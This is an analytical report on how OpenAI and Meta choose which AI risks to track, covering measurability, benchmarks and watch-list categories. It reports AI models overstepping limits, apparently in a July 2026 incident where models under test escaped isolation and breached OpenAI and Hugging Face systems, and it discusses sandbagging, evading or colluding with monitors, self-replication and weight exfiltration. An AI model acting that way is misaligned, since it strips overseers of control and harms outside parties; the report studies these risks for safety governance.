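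Staff could answer the objection by asking who would have to act, whether they have the authority, and how long similar corrections have taken. These questions are harder to answer than whether a remedy exists, but staff would have evidence to draw on. A developer could also treat irreversibility as one factor among several, as the European code of practice does, so that doubt about a remedy would not by itself decide whether to list a risk.

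### Growth, detection and response

Even after people agree to act, the harm may keep growing. If a harm doubles every two months and takes a year to correct, it doubles six times in that year and becomes 64 times larger (2⁶). In general, a harm multiplies by 2^((D + R) / T), where D is the time people take to notice it, R is the time they take to correct it, and T is its doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time to notice | Time to correct | Growth by the end |
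|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 12 months | 2 times |
| 6 months | None | 12 months | 4 times |
| 2 months | None | 6 months | 8 times |
| 2 months | None | 12 months | 64 times |
| 2 months | 6 months | 12 months | 512 times |

A harm that doubles every two months grows 64-fold during a year-long response and 8-fold during a six-month one. If it goes unnoticed for six months before the year-long response begins, it grows 512-fold.

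These differences can decide whether a harm counts as severe. Suppose a new kind of fraud costs people $2 billion a month when the authorities notice it, and they need a year to stop it. If the monthly losses double once a year, the total over that year is about $35 billion. If they double every two months, the total is about $360 billion, which meets OpenAI's threshold for severe harm of hundreds of billions of dollars. If the authorities stopped the faster-growing fraud in six months, the total would be about $40 billion.

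A harm that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year. If correcting it takes a year, people would have to start when it was killing about 31 people a year to keep the rate from ever exceeding 2,000 a year. Few health authorities would notice 31 extra deaths a year spread across a country, let alone trace them to a chatbot.

Real harms do not keep doubling. Fraudsters run out of victims, people become wary, and partial remedies slow the growth before a full remedy is in place. The figures are therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, and they matter most in the early months, when a harm can still grow substantially.

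Whether a harm is remediable depends on how fast it grows and how long detection and response take, but neither company's definition mentions any of these factors. OpenAI comes closer when it discusses catching customers who misuse a model "within an acceptable time frame", but it gives no figure.

The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its own models aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The system examines every token (a small unit of text that a model processes) for signs of trouble. But the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. A short detection time also helps only with harms that are visible on OpenAI's own computers. Fraud losses show up in bank records and missed diagnoses in hospital records, which the company does not see.

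One of OpenAI's thresholds can take months to detect. A model reaches Critical in AI self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up "for several months". Mowshowitz calculates that by the time OpenAI recognised that the threshold had been crossed, it would be at least three generations further on, and probably four, since each new model would speed up the next. He notes that this measure is only a backstop. OpenAI would also reach Critical if it had a research agent better than any human scientist, which should give an earlier warning.

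### Where Meta sends the gradual harms

Meta is more open than OpenAI about what the test excludes. OpenAI says its other safety work covers smaller harms, whereas Meta acknowledges that it also leaves some gradual catastrophes to "other safety and integrity processes outside of the scope of this Framework".

Meta does not name these processes, but its framework describes some general arrangements that might be among them. Every new launch across the company must go through a risk review. An internal governance team periodically examines how Meta manages risk, the board oversees compliance, and an incident response programme collects reports from inside and outside the company. "Integrity" is also Meta's usual word for its work against scams, fake accounts and harmful posts on its platforms, and the company publishes figures on that work.

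None of these arrangements fits a gradual catastrophe well. The launch review takes place before the harm begins. Incident response depends on someone reporting an incident, which may never happen when doctors slowly lose their skills. Enforcement on Facebook and Instagram would not cover harm from Meta models that other companies run on their own computers. The case for leaving out remediable harms depends on monitoring after release, but Meta lists better monitoring among the subjects it still needs to research.

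Meta may have stronger procedures that it does not publish. But its framework assigns no process to any particular gradual harm, and it sets no level of damage that requires action and no deadline for acting. For the risks on its list, by contrast, Meta publishes scenarios and thresholds and names the executives responsible.

OpenAI is more specific about persuasion, naming the rules and investigations it relies on. Its Frontier Governance Framework also covers manipulation, so OpenAI may have documented how it handles a slow harm more because of the law than because of its own criteria.

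Meta also writes in its framework, in a passage on weighing benefits against risks, that "both risks and benefits emerge gradually, and often on different time horizons". If that is true of AI risks in general, a rule that favours sudden harms could leave out much of what Meta expects to happen. Meta could defend excluding gradual harms more easily if it named, for each gradual catastrophe it has considered, the team that watches for it and the point at which that team must act.

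## Measurability and the circle between testing and tracking

A rule requiring a team to act at a certain point is useful only if someone can tell when the team has reached that point. For OpenAI to track a risk, it must be able to "construct or adopt" capability evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

To be tracked, a risk therefore needs an evaluation that somebody can build and whose score rises and falls with the danger. The second condition is much harder to meet. A biologist could write fifty virology questions in a week. But in the 2025 trials, AI improved novices' answers far more than their laboratory work, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model could help someone make a virus.

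In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem, in which researchers first reduce a danger to a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that only 79 tied their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. They also point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to its users.

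OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high recall, meaning they catch nearly every model that has reached a threshold, and high precision, meaning they rarely flag a model that has not. It sets no minimum for either, so staff must decide how good an evaluation has to be before a risk counts as measurable.

### Why a threshold needs a test

Suppose a company promised to withhold any dangerously persuasive model but did not say how it would identify one. Staff who wanted to launch could call each new model safe, more worried colleagues could call it dangerous, and neither group could prove the other wrong. A threshold does not constrain a company if nobody can check whether a model has crossed it. For its tracked categories, OpenAI sets a score before it tests and promises to publish the results, which gives outsiders a standard to hold it to.

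Safeguards are also expensive, as OpenAI found when it monitored Astra. A company that couldn't tell dangerous models from harmless ones would have to put safeguards like these on every model or on none, and under commercial pressure it would probably choose none.

### How an unmeasured risk stays unmeasured

If a company has no evaluation for a risk, the measurability requirement keeps the company from tracking it, so nobody has to test for it before a launch. Managers then give money and staff to the tests that a launch depends on, so nobody builds the missing evaluation and the risk fails the requirement again at the next review.

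This circle closes only if every step holds, and each step has a possible way out.

| Step | What could break it |
|---|---|
| No evaluation, so no tracking | The company counts evaluations it could build as well as those it has |
| No tracking, so no duty to test | A law requires testing anyway |
| No duty to test, so less money and staff | The company sets aside a research budget for untracked risks |
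| Less money and staff, so no evaluation | Outside funders or government institutes pay for one |

OpenAI's wording allows the first of these, because it asks what the company "can construct". But what the company can construct depends on how hard it tries. A hundred specialists could probably build a decent evaluation for most risks in two years, while one person with a month could do so for hardly any. OpenAI does not specify how much effort to assume, so whether a risk is measurable depends on the budget, which depends on how seriously the company already takes the risk.

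When OpenAI split its old autonomy category in 2025, though, it tracked neither long-range autonomy nor autonomous replication because their threat models were immature. A lack of evaluations does not seem to have been the reason, since the company referred to evaluations "applicable to" both. Mowshowitz noted that RepliBench, a public benchmark for autonomous replication built by the British government's AI Security Institute, had come out that same week. So a risk may stay off the list even when an outside body has supplied an evaluation, because it fails another criterion.

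### What public benchmarks cover

If the circle operates, untracked risks should have few evaluations. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many benchmark questions bear on each of the four risks that the European code of practice names. They identified benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google from the companies' public documents. They chose five of these benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, supplied 59% of the questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 30%.

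Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers checked how well three AI models reproduced the labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a kappa of 0.75 for model abilities and 0.82 for behavioural tendencies. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Gemini then labelled all the questions according to the 22 abilities and tendencies listed in the code. The code does not link these to its four risks, so the researchers matched them to the risks themselves.

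| Risk in the European code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 |

The last column counts only questions on the abilities closest to each risk, such as persuading or deceiving people for manipulation, and autonomy and self-reasoning for loss of control. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. But most of the questions they count under manipulation test hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and most of those are ordinary exam questions on which any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Only about a third of one percent of all the questions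 concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The loss-of-control count also falls, because 813 of its 844 questions are about alignment with human values and mostly test knowledge of ethical theories. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

These numbers are poor evidence that companies track whatever is easy to measure. None of the developers discussed here tracks hallucination or bias, which have by far the most questions, but all of them track biological weapons, which have hardly any. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, although the benchmarks contained nothing on automated AI research. Companies seem to have worried about these dangers first and then built or commissioned the tests. That supports a narrower version of the circle, in which companies develop evaluations for a risk because it is on their list, and don't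 do the same for risks they leave off.

The study is limited by its six benchmarks, which mostly test general knowledge and reasoning. It left out specialist tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, although its own survey lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users. The researchers acknowledge that they could not count the confidential evaluations companies also commission. Counting questions also understates expensive research, since a laboratory trial with 153 volunteers contributes no benchmark questions. Errors in the AI labelling matter less, because the gaps are so large.

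More tests have appeared since. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Most of its risk categories now have benchmarks that focus mainly on them. Nine of the benchmarks concern safety when several agents interact, whereas Prandi and colleagues had found no questions about AI systems colluding or conflicting. But no benchmark tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses a long history to save space.

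In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026), Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues used 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks to rate 18 models on the same four European risks. They chose the benchmarks to fit the risks, so this shows that public tests now exist for all four, but not how much attention each risk gets. They describe the coverage as uneven.

Their results are also relevant to whether such tests closely track the danger. The team reworded the questions or placed them in realistic scenarios, and a human rater judged that 83% of a sample of the new versions still tested the same harm. The rate was lowest for manipulation, perhaps because it depends so much on context. When the team counted only each model's worst answer to each question, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. These scores mainly reflect how safely a model behaves, whereas OpenAI's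 test concerns the most a model can do.

### Who pays for an evaluation

No developer appears to publish how much it spends on evaluations for each risk, so the evidence about money and staff is indirect. The best of it comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. The paper scores each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gives on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64.

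The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another explained that offensive content gets more attention because the other subjects are "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". Both remarks fit the circle, because it is hard to get resources for a test that no launch depends on, especially when its subject is vague.

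Measurability does not explain the neglect of environmental costs so well. Developers could measure these costs and used to report them, but reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee's explanation was that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". So a company may neglect a subject it knows how to measure. A more troubling possibility is that a company could call a risk hard to measure because it would rather not know the answer, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether the claim was true.

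Ten interviews is a small sample, and Reuel and colleagues measured what companies reported, which may be less than they tested. Their subjects are also mostly smaller harms than those in safety frameworks. Still, managers presumably weigh costs similarly for any voluntary test.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. They had studied bias and offensive content thoroughly, but they could do little on working conditions or financial costs without the companies' data. Severe risks are similarly hard for outsiders to study, because finding the most a model can do requires a version that rarely refuses, preferably before release, and only the developer can provide one. The circle is therefore strongest for risks that outsiders cannot study without the company's help. Government institutes can sometimes negotiate access, and they also supply tools, such as the British institute's Inspect software,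 on which Emmerson and colleagues built their system.

A legal duty interrupts the circle more directly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the European code's four named risks as a mandatory floor, so a company following the code must assess them even if its own framework does not track them. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. However, a duty to assess a risk does not provide a good way to measure it, which is why OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still exploratory.

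### The charge of bias towards the measurable

Mowshowitz objects that the Preparedness Framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". He thinks a developer that defends only against dangers it can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially with models that can act and copy themselves without human help. In his view, companies should start evaluating risks long before they become problems. OpenAI's 2023 framework had listed "unknown unknowns" as something to look for. Now OpenAI would have to identify such a risk before adding it, which he thinks defeats the purpose.

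Research on benchmarks gives this complaint some support. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks by how well people understood the risks being tested. Of these, 170 (81%) tested known risks with questions fixed in advance. Another 33 looked for new forms of dangers that people anticipated but did not yet understand well. Five covered problems that researchers had documented elsewhere but safety testers usually ignored, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Yu and colleagues describe the usual designs as "optimized for ease of measurement", but caution that their manual counts indicate a trend more than an exact distribution. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reports that measures in AI ethics similarly cluster around a few principles and well-established hazards.

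Most of the people who build these benchmarks do not write safety frameworks, so the bias begins before any company chooses which risks to track. A company that then requires a risk to be measurable carries the bias into its own commitments.

Test results can also give false comfort. Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had tried their dashboard. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. A company that published excellent results on three risks could lead many readers to think it had tested for every important risk.

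Not every gap in the frameworks comes from measurement, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that developers' frameworks tend to cover only some kinds of risk, so that others, such as unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent, receive less emphasis. Testing whether a model will produce such images would be fairly easy. These harms more likely receive less emphasis because they fall short on severity.

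### What defenders can reply

AI Lab Watch, which criticised much of the new framework, thought OpenAI was right to drop unknown unknowns, because the category "never made sense" and the company had ignored it. Nobody can set a threshold for a danger they haven't identified. A company can still run open-ended tests, and the two unusual benchmarks that Yu and colleagues found show that this sometimes works. In one, researchers had models write the test questions and discovered failures that grew worse as models became larger. But a risk found this way still needs its own threshold and test.

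Defenders can also argue that a company may deal with an unmeasured risk by other means, such as usage rules, monitoring or research. OpenAI, for example, promises to work on better measurement for its Research Categories. This argument is convincing where the other means exist and somebody is responsible for them, but it doesn't explain why the company should have no safeguards ready in the meantime.

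The dispute is clearest over loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer calling exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". The assessors replied that the company needed to model the risk anyway. The developer had named deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as tendencies that might make loss of control more likely. Testers can measure both, though probably neither closely tracks the chance that people lose control of an AI system. A company that insisted on close tracking would therefore have no test to use here, and would miss the warning that a rough indicator could give.

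### When a tracked risk stops being measurable

Developers can also become unable to measure a risk they have already listed. An easy test, such as Meta's simple hacking challenges, can show that a model is safe as long as the model fails it. Once models routinely pass, the test can no longer rule out danger, and if most score near 100%, it cannot show which is most capable. Testers then need harder evaluations, which take longer. Companies had newer models by the time the results of the laboratory trial with novices came out. OpenAI wants more automated testing because it releases models more often.

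Published questions also end up in training data, so a model may give memorised answers instead of working them out and look more capable than it is. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI used data from two mathematics benchmarks to train GPT-4. Because of this risk, Emmerson and colleagues excluded the original wording of every question from their final scores.

A model that recognises a test could cause the opposite error. If it deliberately did badly on a biology test, for example, staff might conclude that it was safe. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for a model's ability and tendency to perform very differently in an evaluation than in real use. It suggests that staff either draw out the hidden ability or "use a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored if it had tried. Staff might draw out the ability by training the model briefly on correct answers, since a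 model that already had the skill should improve unusually fast. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had further trained for particular kinds of misuse, but according to AI Lab Watch, it ignored that promise.

Read literally, OpenAI's criteria would let a risk drop off the list when a model defeats its evaluations, because a risk that nobody can measure no longer meets all five. The rules for tracking a risk contain no exception for this case. There is no sign that OpenAI has read them this way, and doing so would be perverse, since a model good enough to defeat its evaluations should worry staff more. OpenAI could fix this with one sentence requiring measurability only when a risk joins the list.

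In cybersecurity, one way to keep measuring ability after exams become too easy is to give the model real problems. On 5 November 2026, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. They had also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of these flaws were new. Such a count has no maximum, and Mozilla can check the Firefox findings independently. But finding no flaws wouldn't prove that a model lacks the ability, because a more skilled user might still succeed. And nobody can safely measure biological ability by asking a model to make real pathogens.

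### Acting on what testers cannot rule out

OpenAI has sometimes responded to uncertain measurements by assuming the worse result. It added controls for Astra when it could not yet rule out Critical cyber abilities. This gave OpenAI about three and a half weeks to gather more evidence and run more evaluations before it issued the formal rating.

Suppose a company sets a threshold at a score of 60%, and a new model scores 45%. Its testers think that better prompts and tools could add up to 20 points. The measured score is below the threshold, but the company applies the safeguards because the testers cannot rule out a score of 65%. If more thorough testing then raises the measured score to 50%, with at most 5 points still to find, the highest plausible score is 55% and the company can lift the safeguards.

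Under this rule, safeguards are due sooner when a risk is poorly measured, so managers have a reason to pay for better evaluations. OpenAI's selection test gives managers the opposite incentive, because the company has no duty to prepare safeguards against a risk that nobody can measure.

The 20 points in the example are what AI Lab Watch calls a safety buffer. It argues that the whole purpose of an evaluation is to establish an upper bound on what a model can do, whereas OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound and does not mention a buffer. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, but without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell when "cannot rule out" will apply, and staff could use a larger margin for one model than for the next.

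The approach can also be too cautious. If testers can never rule anything out, the company will end up putting its heaviest safeguards on every model, and legitimate users will face refusals and delays because of them. The suspicion about Astra turned out to be right, but that is only one case, and a run of false alarms would make the practice much harder to defend inside a company.

So far, OpenAI has applied this reasoning only to models, in categories it already tracks. It could also use the reasoning to choose risks, by tracking any that pass the other four tests unless it can show that its models are well below the level of concern. Without a direct evaluation, it would need a cruder trigger, such as a model's general ability or the computing power used to train it, which European law already treats as a sign of systemic risk. Crude triggers would flag some harmless models. To limit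 this problem, the company could give its staff a year to build a proper evaluation and keep the crude trigger in force until they had one.

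## Research categories and watch lists for risks that fall short

A developer can watch a risk without formally tracking it. OpenAI studies some of the risks that do not meet its criteria for tracking as Research Categories, and Meta describes a similar group as "emerging". The company accepts that a risk on one of these watch lists could lead to severe harm, but it sets no threshold and does not have to keep safeguards ready.

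OpenAI listed five research categories. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI was adding them to cover questions such as whether a model can hide its abilities or prevent a shutdown.

| Research Category | What a model would be able to do | OpenAI's "potential response" |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, with no human directing it, that amounts to a High-level threat such as a cyberattack | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment |
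| Sandbagging | Perform very differently in a safety test than in real use | Draw out the hidden ability, or assume a cautious upper bound |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, without using abilities from a Tracked Category | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Weaken the safeguards placed on it, for example by colluding with a model that oversees it | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require safeguards that withstand this ability |
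| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone make a radiological weapon, or get a nuclear one much sooner, without anyone noticing | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI does not specify what evidence would trigger these responses. It would presumably start tracking replication once a model could do it, but by then the company would already need the thresholds and safeguards it is supposed to prepare through tracking.

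### Meta's emerging outcomes

Meta's list, published in April 2026, covers nuclear and radiological weapons, physical autonomy, and further ways of losing control of AI. Meta left these outcomes out of the framework itself because, it said, methods for evaluating them were still "too nascent".

Physical autonomy is the most developed entry. Meta gives the example of AI directing machinery, such as a swarm of commercial drones, to injure people or destroy infrastructure much more easily than human operators could. It also sketches a test it may adopt, in which staff would ask the model to reach fairly simple goals in simulation, such as landing a drone on a particular piece of furniture. If the model failed, they could rule out the danger in the real world. If it succeeded, they might repeat the test under controlled real conditions.

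A test like this only has to show that a model that fails it is harmless, so it doesn't need to track severe harm closely. Staff could build one long before they had a complete threat model, and Meta could use it on every new model now.

The loss-of-control entries concern human oversight and containment. In a containment failure, a model might copy its own weights out of the company, or acquire money and computing power to pursue its objectives. Meta expects to need new kinds of monitoring for these scenarios, including monitoring of how models are used inside the company. Meta promises least in its nuclear entry, saying only that it will keep discussing with experts "whether and how" to run evaluations.

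Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is its Tracked Capability Levels, but these cover smaller harms in areas already on its list, rather than risks it is still deciding whether to track. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a watch list of sorts, which included cyber operations as an ability to investigate before setting a threshold. The company has since reorganised its policy around Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

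### What a place on a watch list requires

| | OpenAI, Tracked Category | OpenAI, Research Category | Meta, emerging outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Every covered model before release | No schedule | No schedule |
| Threshold | High and Critical | None | None |
| Research | Maintain the threat model and evaluations | Develop threat models and evaluations | Continue developing threat scenarios and consulting experts |
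| Review | Periodically, or on significant new information | Periodically | Whole framework at least every twelve months |
| Published findings | Test results for major releases | Summaries "where feasible" | No specific promise |
| Deadline for a decision | Not applicable | None | None |
| Rule for promotion | Not applicable | None beyond the five criteria | None beyond the four criteria |

AI Lab Watch welcomed the Research Categories but found it unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure them. It also noticed that OpenAI mentions only Tracked Categories in its promise to publish test results. Several responses in OpenAI's table depend on someone having discovered the ability, so a category that nobody measures regularly might never trigger them.

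The lack of a timetable could cause long delays. Suppose OpenAI reviewed a category once a year, needed six months to write thresholds and tests after deciding to track it, and three more to build safeguards. If a model showed the ability the day after a review, the safeguards would be ready 21 months later. If staff had already written the thresholds and tests, the wait would be at most 15 months. OpenAI also has a fast track for its Safety Advisory Group to process urgent reports when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. Someone would have to request it, but it could remove most of the wait for a review.

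Version 2 also does not name a team to carry out the reviews, though it says that the Safety Advisory Group will receive the results. The 2023 beta made OpenAI's Preparedness team responsible for sending the group regular reports with the latest evidence and recommended changes.

### Abilities that weaken other safeguards

OpenAI gives two reasons for putting a capability in this tier. Some capabilities need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could weaken the safeguards the Tracked Categories depend on. OpenAI does not sort its five categories by reason, but nuclear weapons and replication clearly fall under the first, and sandbagging and undermining safeguards under the second. Long-range autonomy fits both, because OpenAI considers the threat model for it immature, and because it matters largely for letting a model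 carry out a tracked danger, such as a cyberattack, with no human attacker.

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous action in 1% of the situations where it could, and a monitoring system stops 95% of those attempts. The action succeeds once in 2,000 situations. If the model learns to evade the monitor half the time, the action succeeds once in 200. The risk has grown tenfold, although the model is no better at hacking or biology and its scores in the Tracked Categories haven't changed.

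Further research could make replication ready for tracking, but not sandbagging, because even a perfect test for sandbagging would not make it a direct cause of thousands of deaths. OpenAI therefore attaches conditions to the Tracked Categories instead. For example, if a model is High in cybersecurity and can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI may require safeguards that work despite that ability.

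This arrangement is sensible, but the conditions on undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy apply only to models rated High or Critical. A model that hid its biological knowledge during testing might be rated below High and so would not be subject to them. OpenAI's response to sandbagging is supposed to prevent this, but staff would have to look for sandbagging in every model, which OpenAI does not commit to doing. AI Lab Watch adds that a scheming model could misbehave so rarely that it never did so during testing, and that OpenAI "doesn't really have a plan" for models that undermine their safeguards.

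Meta includes much the same abilities on its main list, under loss of control. Its staff check whether a model can change its performance on a safety test when they try to make it do so, and whether it can do a main task well while secretly pursuing a side task with a conflicting aim. A model that can do either moves on to harder, more realistic tests. In some of these, Meta counts the danger as present if staff cannot rule out that the model is evading detection.

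Meta also proposes limits on how a model tends to behave. Its examples are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. The second score appears to be the share of scenarios in which the model misbehaves, which would mean a model could misbehave in half of them and still be acceptable. Meta says these figures may change. They are lenient, but they show that a company with nearly the same inclusion criteria as OpenAI can set thresholds for abilities that OpenAI only studies.

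### Why nuclear weapons moved down

OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological weapons, together with biological and chemical ones, from December 2023 until April 2025. When it moved the nuclear and radiological category to the research tier, it acknowledged that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public. But it argued that a working weapon takes significant expertise, much of it classified, as well as fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. It concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context".

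OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria nuclear weapons failed. The argument about classified knowledge concerns measurability, and the argument about physical barriers concerns plausibility. Nuclear weapons did not fail on severity, since OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be of "substantially greater severity" and says it will prioritise research on them for that reason.

Physical barriers affect some actors more than others. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1% chance of getting enough fissile material, and a state with its own nuclear industry has an 80% chance. If a model raises each one's chance of completing the remaining work from 10% to 50%, the group's overall chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the state's from 8% to 40%. Both chances increase fivefold, but the state's rises by 32 percentage points and the group's by only 0.4. The argument about materials is therefore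 strong when applied to terrorists but weak when applied to governments, which OpenAI's definition does not exclude.

OpenAI also says little about radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so it needs neither fissile material nor a nuclear weapon design. OpenAI calls these risks "related but distinct" and says its nuclear work informs its work on them, but it gives no separate reason for moving them. They would probably have trouble passing its severity test, since a dirty bomb is unlikely to kill thousands of people, though cleaning up a city centre could be extremely expensive. Meta's explanation likewise concerns access to materials for nuclear weapons and doesn't address radiological ones.

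Google DeepMind's framework still covers nuclear weapons. Anthropic's thresholds now refer mainly to chemical and biological weapons, but it has worked on nuclear risk with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The agency began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting in 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

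This weakens OpenAI's argument about classified knowledge. OpenAI's criterion is whether it can "construct or adopt" evaluations, so it could adopt one that a government had built. But Anthropic's classifier recognises dangerous conversations and does not measure how much a model could help a weapons programme. A government might also tell a company only whether its model had passed, leaving the public no results to check. So OpenAI could probably track nuclear weapons, but outsiders would learn less from its nuclear tests than from its biological ones.

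OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and tests whether they do. These tests don't measure what dangerous information the underlying model could give someone who steals the weights or gets past the refusals. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a document for regulators, also covers nuclear weapons, while its main framework lists nuclear risk as a subject for research.

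Meta's 2025 framework did not mention nuclear weapons, so the company increased its attention to them by adding them to its emerging list in 2026. OpenAI reduced its attention to them when it moved them down in 2025, and the two companies now give them about the same status.

### How OpenAI divided model autonomy

The 2023 beta had a single category for model autonomy. A model reached the Critical level if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal human direction, escape OpenAI's security, or carry out AI research by itself. In version 2, OpenAI kept tracking AI research under the category of self-improvement, a distinct risk that it said needed different evaluations. It moved long-range autonomy and replication to the research tier because their threat models were immature.

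Reactions were mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication and the evasion of safeguards. It is doubtful, though, that the emphasis on replication became stronger. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under that rule, a model rated above medium for autonomy could not be released unless mitigations lowered the rating. Since version 2, the ability to replicate does not by itself prevent a release, because the framework sets no threshold for it.

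OpenAI's definition also makes it hard to promote replication to a Tracked Category. It covers only severe harm that a model causes "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". If a model spread by breaking into other companies' computers, the danger would count as a cybersecurity risk. This avoids counting one danger twice, and cybersecurity carries stricter duties anyway. But the cyber thresholds measure how well a model attacks, not whether anyone could find and switch off every copy afterwards. Hacking is an obvious way for a model to get computing power, so the definition leaves out many of the most realistic cases of replication.

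### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI got direct evidence about abilities on its research list. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards to test the full extent of the risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then systems at Hugging Face, a company nobody had instructed them to target.

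The incident comes close to two of the five definitions: long-range autonomy, because the models carried out a cyberattack that no human directed, and undermining safeguards, because they defeated controls placed on them. OpenAI's account does not describe the models copying themselves or underperforming on tests, so the incident provides little evidence about replication or sandbagging. The match with long-range autonomy is imperfect because that definition requires actions that amount to a High-level threat, and it is debatable whether this attack was that serious.

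Tracking these abilities might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's duties at the High level mostly begin with release or large-scale internal use, and these models were still in testing. But making the abilities a Tracked Category would have required OpenAI to test each new model for them and have the Safety Advisory Group approve a threat model. The company left these models unmonitored because it underestimated what they could do, and regular tests might have corrected that.

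OpenAI's response went well beyond the duties in its framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company stopped all work on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It later restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, and it checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. It also isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and reduced accounts' permanent access.

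When OpenAI's monitoring system raises an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The company is also training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. In November, OpenAI described a system of containment during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model.

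By using Sol as the cut-off, OpenAI applies these safeguards based on a model's general capability, without first showing that the particular model can escape. This is the kind of crude trigger that would suit a risk nobody can measure well. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company wants the whole industry to do something similar. OpenAI proposed that the first shared threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. It also suggested several evaluations as shared benchmarks, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text.

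OpenAI's published framework covers the danger of a model that can evade monitoring under "undermining safeguards", which it lists only as a research category. OpenAI now thinks this danger is important enough to justify limiting how capable anyone's models become, so the framework may be out of date. OpenAI intends to rewrite it, and The Next Web reported that outside organisations would take part.

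### A staging post or a place to leave risks

OpenAI does not appear to have promoted any Research Category in the more than nineteen months since it created them. The clearest case of a developer adding a new risk to its main list is Meta with loss of control. That risk did not come from a watch list, because Meta's earlier framework had none. Meta's watch list is now less than eight months old, so it is too early to expect promotions from it.

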